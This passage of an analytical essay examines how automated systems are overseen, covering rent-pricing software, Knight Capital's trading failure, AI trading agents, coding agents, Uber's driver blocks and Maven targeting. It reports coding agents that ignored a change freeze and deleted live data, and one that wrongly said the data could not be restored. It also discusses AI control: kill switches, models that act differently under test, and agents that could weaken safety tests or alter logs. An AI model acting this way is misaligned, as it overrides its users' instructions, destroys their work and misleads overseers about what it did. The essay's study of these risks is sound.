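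Charging more works only if tenants can't easily find something cheaper nearby, so each landlord benefits when its neighbours also charge more. "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system," said Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main developers. ProPublica found that in one Seattle postcode, ten companies managed 70% of the apartments in larger buildings, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

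Property managers could reject the software's recommendations. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, saw new lettings slow "to a crawl" after it recommended steep increases. She and her colleagues challenged the increases, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. But former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage wanted pricing decisions made outside the building, partly because Roper believed that leasing agents had too much empathy with tenants. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, thought some resistance was healthy and said that managers who approved every rent "basically have a blindfold on and are pushing a button".

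When a landlord turned on RealPage's automatic-acceptance setting, recommended rents took effect without anyone approving them, as long as the change stayed within limits chosen beforehand. The manager's job became much like that of Walmart's buyers, who set limits and leave the individual negotiations to software. In its later lawsuit, the US Justice Department cited the setting as one of the ways RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations.

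### How tenants found out

Much of this was never secret. In a promotional video at a 2021 conference, RealPage executive Andrew Bowen said he thought the software was "driving" recent rent increases. Years earlier, the head of Camden Property Trust, an early user, had told a trade publication that the share of tenants leaving rose by about 15 percentage points after the company adopted YieldStar, while revenue grew by 7.4%. In 2017 the Justice Department also spent months examining RealPage's purchase of a competing product, Lease Rent Options, and let the deal go ahead.

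Tenants could feel the effect of rent-setting software on their rent without knowing that it existed, unlike the English students, who had heard of the grading formula before it affected them. At the start of the pandemic, Kaylee Hutchinson's landlord in Boston told her that the market rate for her apartment was 6.5% above her rent, even though people were fleeing the city. A few weeks later she saw a vacant apartment in the same building advertised for less. She wondered whether an algorithm was why the staff were so inflexible, but she did not know that her landlord used RealPage.

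Tenants were already angry before ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022. The month before, protesters had seized the stage at a conference of the National Multifamily Housing Council, the landlords' trade association, to describe how their families had struggled to find affordable homes. The investigation gave tenants a company to blame and an explanation of how rents might be rising together, and they began filing class actions that October.

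The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage so that its software could help them align their rents, and that the company had illegally monopolised the market for such software. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the case.

In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine. Its software would no longer be allowed to use competitors' confidential data when calculating a rent, and any confidential data used to train it would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

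A New York law in force since December 2025 bans landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using several landlords' data. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids companies in any industry to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices.

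RealPage has always denied wrongdoing. In 2022 it told ProPublica that it used aggregated data legally and gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It argued that landlords who set rents by hand often phone competitors to ask about their rents, and that this carries a greater risk of collusion than software does. It also pointed out that the software lowers rents when demand falls.

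RealPage has a point about the limits of the evidence. The United States has too few homes, and rents would have risen in many cities without the software. ProPublica found that rents had risen 42% since 2012 in a Seattle building that used YieldStar, and 33% in similar buildings downtown, but one building can't show what caused the difference. RealPage's own advertising is harder to reconcile with its defence. It promised landlords returns 3% to 7% above the market, though companies do exaggerate when they advertise.

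### What people objected to

Little of the opposition was about the absence of a human. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. By this test, a human in RealPage's place would have been just as objectionable. The settlement and the state laws reflect similar reasoning. They restrict shared data and coordinated prices, and they do not exempt landlords whose staff approve each rent.

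Tami Drougas, who oversees three buildings in and around Seattle, refused to use rent-setting software because "it takes the humanity out of what we do". Tenants might have had more success with a leasing agent who sympathised with them. But most of them probably cared more about how much rent they paid than about whether a person set it.

Journalists had also described Pactum's software, in 2021 and 2023, but nothing comparable followed, so publicity alone was evidently not enough. When Walmart saves 3% on shopping carts, the money comes out of the income of scattered suppliers, many of whom say they like the arrangement, and shoppers may even benefit if Walmart passes the saving on. RealPage's clients were businesses too, but households paid the recommended rents, and they could sue and vote. Whether an audience can form therefore depends less on whether the customer is a business than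 on who ends up paying and whether they can connect their loss to the software.

Public pressure did little to bring human decision-makers back. The federal settlement limits the data RealPage's software can use but still allows it to recommend rents.

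## Automated trading: control by hard limits, without public demand

Years before the RealPage settlement, regulators had also limited stock-trading software without banning it. This software decides how and where to send share orders thousands of times a second, and few people outside finance have ever asked for human traders back. Public pressure therefore accounts for almost none of the restraints on automated trading.

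### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to wherever shares were available. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated how the router failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

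- 2003: Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- 2005: Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
- Late July 2012: Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.
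- 1 August, 8:01am: An internal system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

When the first orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without a signal for when to stop. The router turned 212 small orders from ordinary investors into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trades made up over half the volume in 37 of the stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

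Knight lost an average of about $170,000 for every second the fault lasted, while the router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. If a person took five seconds to approve each trade, Knight would have needed about 7,400 people working without a break. Blocking every order until someone approved it would have stopped the faulty trades, but only by stopping Knight's normal business too. Having someone approve the 212 original orders would not have helped either, because there was nothing wrong with them.

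Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. If they built up at a roughly even pace, a working limit would have stopped the router within seconds. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and for having no procedure to shut the router down when it malfunctioned.

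### The controls on trading

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, a crash did attract wider public notice. US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by 998.5 points. Regulators traced the trigger to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose value follows a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even as prices collapsed.

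The main American control on individual firms is the Market Access Rule. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange, including when customers trade through that connection. Brokers must block any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

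The rule had applied to Knight for a year when the router failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed little beyond that mistake. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss from the router failure was 38 times the penalty, and eleven months after the failure Knight's parent company merged with another trading company, GETCO.

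A second control, the circuit breaker, pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. After the flash crash, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to recover. Chilton served on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. American exchanges already had market-wide breakers, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Within weeks, the exchanges added pauses for individual stocks. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close has normally halted all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. A market-wide breaker probably would not have stopped Knight, which had little effect on the index because it was buying and selling in similar amounts.

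Since January 2018, European Union Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on every trading venue they use. It cannot undo completed trades. Another required control, well suited to a fault like Knight's, switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated trades until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

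### Who wanted the limits

None of these controls puts a person back in charge of individual trades, and the people who pushed for them did not ask for that. After the joint report on the flash crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro wanted further measures to keep markets "fair, efficient and resilient", according to ThinkAdvisor (2010). Exchanges want investors to trust their prices. A broker that lets a customer trade through its connection may have to cover the customer's losses, so it has its own reason to cap them.

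The general public had little to object to. The investors behind Knight's 212 orders got their trades. Others who traded the same stocks that morning paid more or less than they otherwise would have, and would have had trouble working out which. The flash crash was far more visible and may have led regulators to act sooner, but people were alarmed far more by the fall in prices than by the absence of a human trader.

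Specialist overseers can therefore control a field even when the public does not demand legitimacy. In trading, they can demand a firm's internal records, reconstruct what happened order by order and fine the firm, none of which a protest movement can do. But they can be late, as in the Knight case. The rule existed and the firm believed it complied, but the SEC did not establish that it was in violation until after the money was lost.

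### When AI agents trade

Knight's router only followed instructions its programmers had written, even if they had forgotten them, whereas an AI agent could devise its own trading strategy. As of 2026, financial firms seem to be keeping such agents away from the most important decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. The committee, which monitors risks to the UK's financial system as a whole, said a key reason was that firms found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks outweighed the gains.

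Firms are giving agents more freedom elsewhere. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, published in October, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, while only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they are weak evidence about trading. Traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). As with Maersk's supplier contracts, firms keep people in the process out of caution, not because of any outside demand.

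The authorities worry most about agents that act alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that AI-based strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and react the same way under stress, amplifying the shock. Limits on each firm do not prevent this. Suppose 100 funds use agents built on similar models, and each fund may sell at most $50 million a minute. If bad news leads every agent to sell at its limit, the funds together sell $5 billion a minute, even though no agent has malfunctioned or communicated with another.

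A firm also has less reason to prevent this than to prevent a failure like Knight's, since much of the damage falls on others. In March, the Bank's committee warned that firms' private incentives might not take account of harms such as "financial markets more prone to sharp movements". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, has since named collusion between trading agents as another danger.

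The remedies under discussion are again mostly limits. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She thought relying on a human to check everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is also running simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a possible break with years of insistence that existing rules were enough. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

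The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects risks to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the financial system as AI agents gain autonomy, but it does not conclude that anyone should rush to write rules.

Most of this happens without a public audience. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that if the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament provides some outside pressure. Its Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank denied in a letter (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance, according to the headline of Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*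 (2026). The MPs were pressing specialists to look harder at the risks, not asking for a person to approve each trade.

### Hard limits and human sign-off

Trading suggests an objection to legitimacy demand, which may produce a token human overseer where a hard limit would protect people better. In Waldman and Martin's surveys, a single sentence about a professional overseer made a program seem far more legitimate, although it did not establish whether the overseer could stop anything. An organisation under public pressure can therefore satisfy the public by hiring an overseer, without ever building a hard limit.

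Human sign-off at Knight did not make up for the missing connection between a $2 million limit and the router. Eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate for 2012. The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive signed it without noticing.

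A hard limit works only if someone can measure the harm, or at least something that rises with it. Brokers can count dollars and shares, but a parole board has no such number for unfair refusals, which look the same as fair ones in the statistics. For parole decisions, a person who hears the prisoner and has to give reasons may be the better protection, if she has the time and authority to disagree with the software.

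Some public decisions could have had hard limits, though. The Australian government could have arranged for Robodebt to be suspended automatically once tribunals had overturned, say, one in twenty of the debts they reviewed. But if ministers who were counting on the savings had chosen that threshold, they would have had a strong reason to set it high or leave it out. Brokers also choose their own thresholds under the Market Access Rule, but a broker that chooses badly stands to lose its own money.

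Limits and people can also work together. A person can't approve 1,500 trades a second, but can take ten minutes to find out why trading stopped. There is time for this when the EU's rules require a member of staff to restart a trading system that has switched itself off.

### Would the same limits work for AI research?

An AI company could borrow some of these controls. It could cap the computing power an AI agent uses or the number of machines it can reach, and cut the agent off automatically when it reaches the cap. This would stop a runaway process like Knight's.

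A limit on computing would do less to prevent loss of control. A broker can roughly estimate how much it could lose from the size of an order, but nobody knows how to estimate danger from hours of computing. An AI system that quietly weakened the safety tests for its successor might use no more computing power than it would by doing the job properly. Knight's mistake cost it money within minutes, while weakened tests might go unnoticed for months. Knight also bore most of its own loss. An AI company would share the harm with everyone else, so self-interest would restrain it less, as the Bank's committee fears with herding.

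A trader's order normally has to pass through a broker and an exchange, and either can reject it. By contrast, an AI company can use a model for its own research without another organisation's approval. Outside evaluators may examine the model, but they generally cannot block its use.

A kill switch also works only if the system does not get around it. Power Peg could not hide what it was doing or avoid being switched off. Breeden asked what would happen if AI models became harder to evaluate and control, given evidence that some already behave differently in tests than in real use. A company could test its limits on such a model, see them hold every time, and still not know whether they would hold in real use.

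## Cooling plants, software code and dismissals: decisions inside a company

In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres, within hard limits similar to those on trading software. Other companies have since let AI agents change live software, and some have let programs cut off workers' income. The decisions about workers have drawn most of the sustained opposition.

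### How Google's operators stopped approving each change

Servers give off heat, and the equipment that removes it uses a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that removed this step. Every five minutes, it did the following:

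1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use.
3. The system discarded any action it had low confidence in, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within a list of safety constraints.
4. It sent the instructions to the data centre, where a separate local system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

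The idea of reducing human involvement came from the operators, who were closest to the decision and had complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They had little to lose, since the system took over a chore and they could still overrule it. They had also written one of the two lists of constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the equipment switched automatically to a neutral state. The five minutes between decisions also gave people some time to step in, which Knight Capital's staff did not have.

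Google reported that cooling took 12% less energy than before when the system started, and about 30% less nine months later. These are the company's own figures and exclude the servers. Some of the system's methods, such as using winter weather to make the water colder than normal, surprised the operators. Google had set narrow limits on the system at first and planned to widen them to save more energy.

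Google announced all this publicly, and hardly anyone seems to have objected. The system harmed no identifiable person. If it had failed, people might have lost access to their email for a while without learning why. Outsiders had no way to check how far Google later widened the limits, which would determine how much damage a bad instruction could do.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

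A coding agent is harder to restrict than a cooling system because it writes software, runs commands, and can do whatever its account permits, including deleting things.

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's agent on an app with a live database. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent always to show him its proposals first, but it deleted the database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and got it back, as Vanlightly recounts on his blog.

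Outsiders learned of the deletion because Lemkin posted about it as it happened. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that the deletion was a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These messages are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about the backup.

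Two days after Lemkin's complaint, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit was already separating the databases that customers experiment on from their live ones, according to NDTV. Lemkin's freeze had apparently been only an instruction, and nothing blocked an agent that ignored it. Knight's $2 million limit had the same weakness. Separating the databases, Replit's main remedy, creates a technical barrier that protects customers even when nobody is watching the agent.

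As a paying customer with a large following, Lemkin had leverage, and he announced that he would never trust Replit again. A Fast Company article, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, presented the episode as a warning that amateur programmers may overestimate what coding agents can do.

### Amazon and the dispute over Kiro

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had a similar incident in December 2025, but the public did not hear of it until 2026. Amazon wrote an internal report and did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Four people familiar with the matter then talked to the *Financial Times*.

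The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the sources' account. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. It decided it was best to delete part of the system and rebuild it, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes. One source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

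Amazon replied in a blog post that the interruption was due to "user error", because someone had given a role the wrong permissions, and that any tool or person could have caused it. Amazon said it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also rejected as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

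Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the same system. Gizmodo answered that no person did. Both claims can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. An engineer might well have hesitated to delete a system that customers were using. Amazon's remedy also suggests that the permissions were only part of the problem, since the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, without any public demand for it.

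The dispute matters for the condition that outsiders can trace a decision to a machine and its owner. Even after the leak, readers had to choose between the accounts of anonymous insiders and Amazon, which sells the tool. If Amazon is right that no customer contacted it, the outage alone would probably never have led anyone outside the company to Kiro.

### Other deletions, and how much freedom agents have

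People who hear of such a deletion don't necessarily want a human to take over the agent's work. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an agent had wiped three months of his customers' data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the AI model it used, Claude Opus, among others. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, people online directed their anger largely at Crane, who had trusted the agent. The headline quotes a commenter who thought it was entirely "this guy's" fault.

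Such cases are no longer rare. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season from a production server. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its count may still be too low, because many companies have no reason to publicise a deletion they repaired.

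A count of accidents doesn't measure how often firms let agents act without approval. The Bank of England and FCA survey is partial evidence for financial firms, which often let agents act within set restrictions but rarely gave them broad autonomy. It doesn't cover software companies, where agents may well have more freedom. A company's official policy may also differ from what its engineers do when fixing a broken system late at night.

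### Drivers whom software cut off

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passengers' ratings. It temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent block. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the app. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban on fully automated decisions and for not informing drivers properly.

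The regulators objected explicitly to the absence of a human. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", as quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Neither the exam students nor RealPage's tenants demanded human review so clearly. It is less certain that the drivers wanted this most. They had lost their income, and many might have accepted an accurate automated decision that restored it.

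Workers are a borderline case of an audience, because many of them belong to the organisation that makes the decision. But a driver has no part in the decision to block her, and she can take it to a union, a regulator or a newspaper, as an outsider could.

The drivers were blocked one at a time, just as Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time. In France, 171 drivers took their cases to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group that helped by putting them together and complaining to CNIL in 2020. The case then moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The fine came six years after the complaint and about four years after the practice had ended. Uber told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago, now uses human reviews and lets drivers appeal (ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions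 of accounts* (2026)). The complaint may have hastened that change, but Uber could also have made it for other reasons.

Uber has appealed against the fine and may never pay the full amount. PPC Land reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the EU's data protection law has been overturned in court or is still being challenged.

Automated blocks also seem to be wrong quite often. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers later cleared their names. These are workers' own accounts, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if the figures are roughly right, a careful person could have prevented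 many of the blocks.

Software can also weaken workers' leverage. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work. Its system reduced their access to later shifts even when they had been ill or on strike. This gave riders a reason not to strike, which is one of the few ways they can put pressure on a company.

### The Platform Work Directive

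The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that organise work such as food delivery and ride-hailing through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU do such work. Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, which goes further than the AI Act's oversight duty. The rule also protects self-employed people.

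The directive gives workers much of what public pressure needs:

- **Knowledge.** A platform must tell workers that it uses automated systems, which data count and how heavily. It must inform their representatives before it introduces a system.
- **A decision they can trace.** A blocked worker must get written reasons by the day the block takes effect, and access to a contact person with the authority to explain it. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.
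- **Contact with one another.** Platforms must provide a private channel for workers to talk to each other and to their representatives, and must not monitor it. Robodebt's victims had nothing like this.
- **Leverage.** Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their systems. With more than 250 workers in a country, the platform also pays for an expert to advise the representatives, within reason. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the same ceiling as in the Uber case, 4% of worldwide turnover.

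Even so, a platform could reduce the human decision to a formality. An employee who confirmed 300 blocks in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the driver's side of the story. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the decisions. The directive partly addresses this risk by requiring platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee the systems. These people must have the authority to override the systems and be protected from dismissal for doing so. Article 10(5) doesn't say how long a person must spend on a case.

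Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a blocked driver still has to rely on Article 22 of the data protection regulation.

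Platform workers can wait years for a law passed in Brussels to reach them, even when the issue has an audience. Fourteen unions of delivery workers lobbied Greece's labour ministry in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, saw an "urgent need for action" and called on the government to produce a bill before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Elsewhere, unions fear that governments will use the new law to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

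The directive also leaves out most employees. A warehouse worker whose employer's software recommends her dismissal is usually not doing platform work. Her protections are Article 22 and, from December 2027, the AI Act's oversight rules.

### Who speaks up about an agent's permissions

None of these rights would have applied to Kiro, because the directive covers systems that monitor workers or significantly affect them, and an agent that can delete a cloud service does neither. Amazon's engineers were still an audience of a kind, because they knew what the agent could do before anyone outside did. The public heard of the incident only because insiders leaked it. But management wanted engineers to use the tool more. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that it had set a goal for 80% of them to use it every week and was tracking adoption. Gizmodo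 reports that engineers would have preferred rival tools such as Claude, which suggests that at least some of their discontent was about which AI they used.

An agent's permissions probably matter more for keeping AI under control than a driver's account does, even though the driver suffers more. Uber's software could block people, but nothing suggests that it could alter the systems it ran on. An agent with an operator's permissions can delete what it is supposed to repair. With the wrong permissions, it could also change the logs, backups and access rules that people would need to stop it. Neither Replit's agent nor Kiro is known to have done this, and people repaired the damage in both cases. But a company used to giving a clumsy agent broad permissions may give the same ones to a much more capable successor. This could also happen at AI companies, where agents already write much of the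 code.

This doesn't apply to every decision about machines. Google's system could affect only cooling, and two sets of constraints checked its instructions, so it posed little risk to human control however few people were watching. Google built those checks before it let the system control the cooling, whereas Amazon made peer review mandatory only after an outage. Companies have good reason to prevent deletions, which are expensive and hard to miss. They have less reason to look for an agent that quietly gives itself more access than it needs, because the extra access does them no harm until something goes wrong.

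## Choosing military targets with AI: Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

Amazon let a coding agent change live systems without anyone reviewing the changes. The US military says it never gives software that much freedom when choosing what to bomb. Its main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, proposes targets and weapons, and a person approves each strike. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and one of the buildings they hit that day was a primary school.

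### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon, the US defence department, started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir has since turned it into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. Two explainers, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, describe the software and the planning around it. Put together, a strike goes roughly like this:

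1. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, often long before a war. They also keep a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
2. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
3. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets on the user's screen, and analysts check the labels.
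4. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of the strike would be, and the commander decides.
6. A user sends the order from the same screen, then watches the result through the sensors.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting unit that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

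The role of Claude, the AI model Anthropic supplied for Maven, is less clear. Defense One describes it as an add-on that makes the system easier to use and does not recommend targets. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Pentagon has not published enough to show which account is correct.

Much about Maven was public before the war. Google, the first main contractor, had left in 2018 after its employees protested. The Pentagon described in 2024 how Maven helps soldiers find and strike targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025 (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Bloomberg also published Pentagon figures in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather, while human analysts identified 84% (Air Force Times). The software has improved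 a great deal since then.

Outsiders could not see the individual decisions, so they could do little to check whether Maven made strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the software's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm had increased, though that alone doesn't show that Maven was responsible. The analysis appeared in November 2026, nine years after the project began.

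### One target every 86 seconds

A pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could take longer than that because many analysts work in parallel. If 50 teams had each checked 20 targets over the day, they would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners had also prepared lists in advance, so some targets may have had weeks of scrutiny, and others none since someone first entered them in the database. The pace later fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 325 a day after the first day.

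People involved in the operation offer better evidence that checking got worse. Officials told Bloomberg that the pace of the opening day left less time for additional confirmation, and that work on target lists took minutes when it had once taken hours (summarised in Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, insisted in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to go along with what a machine proposes. Both could be right, because a person who approves a target makes the final decision even if she spends only ten seconds on it. She sees a file that someone else has assembled, with coordinates,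 a label and a recommended weapon, and nothing in it prompts her to check whether the building's label is still accurate.

### The school in Minab

At about 11:20 a.m. on 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had started, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

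Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, including an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths, and Iranian officials have reported more than 175.

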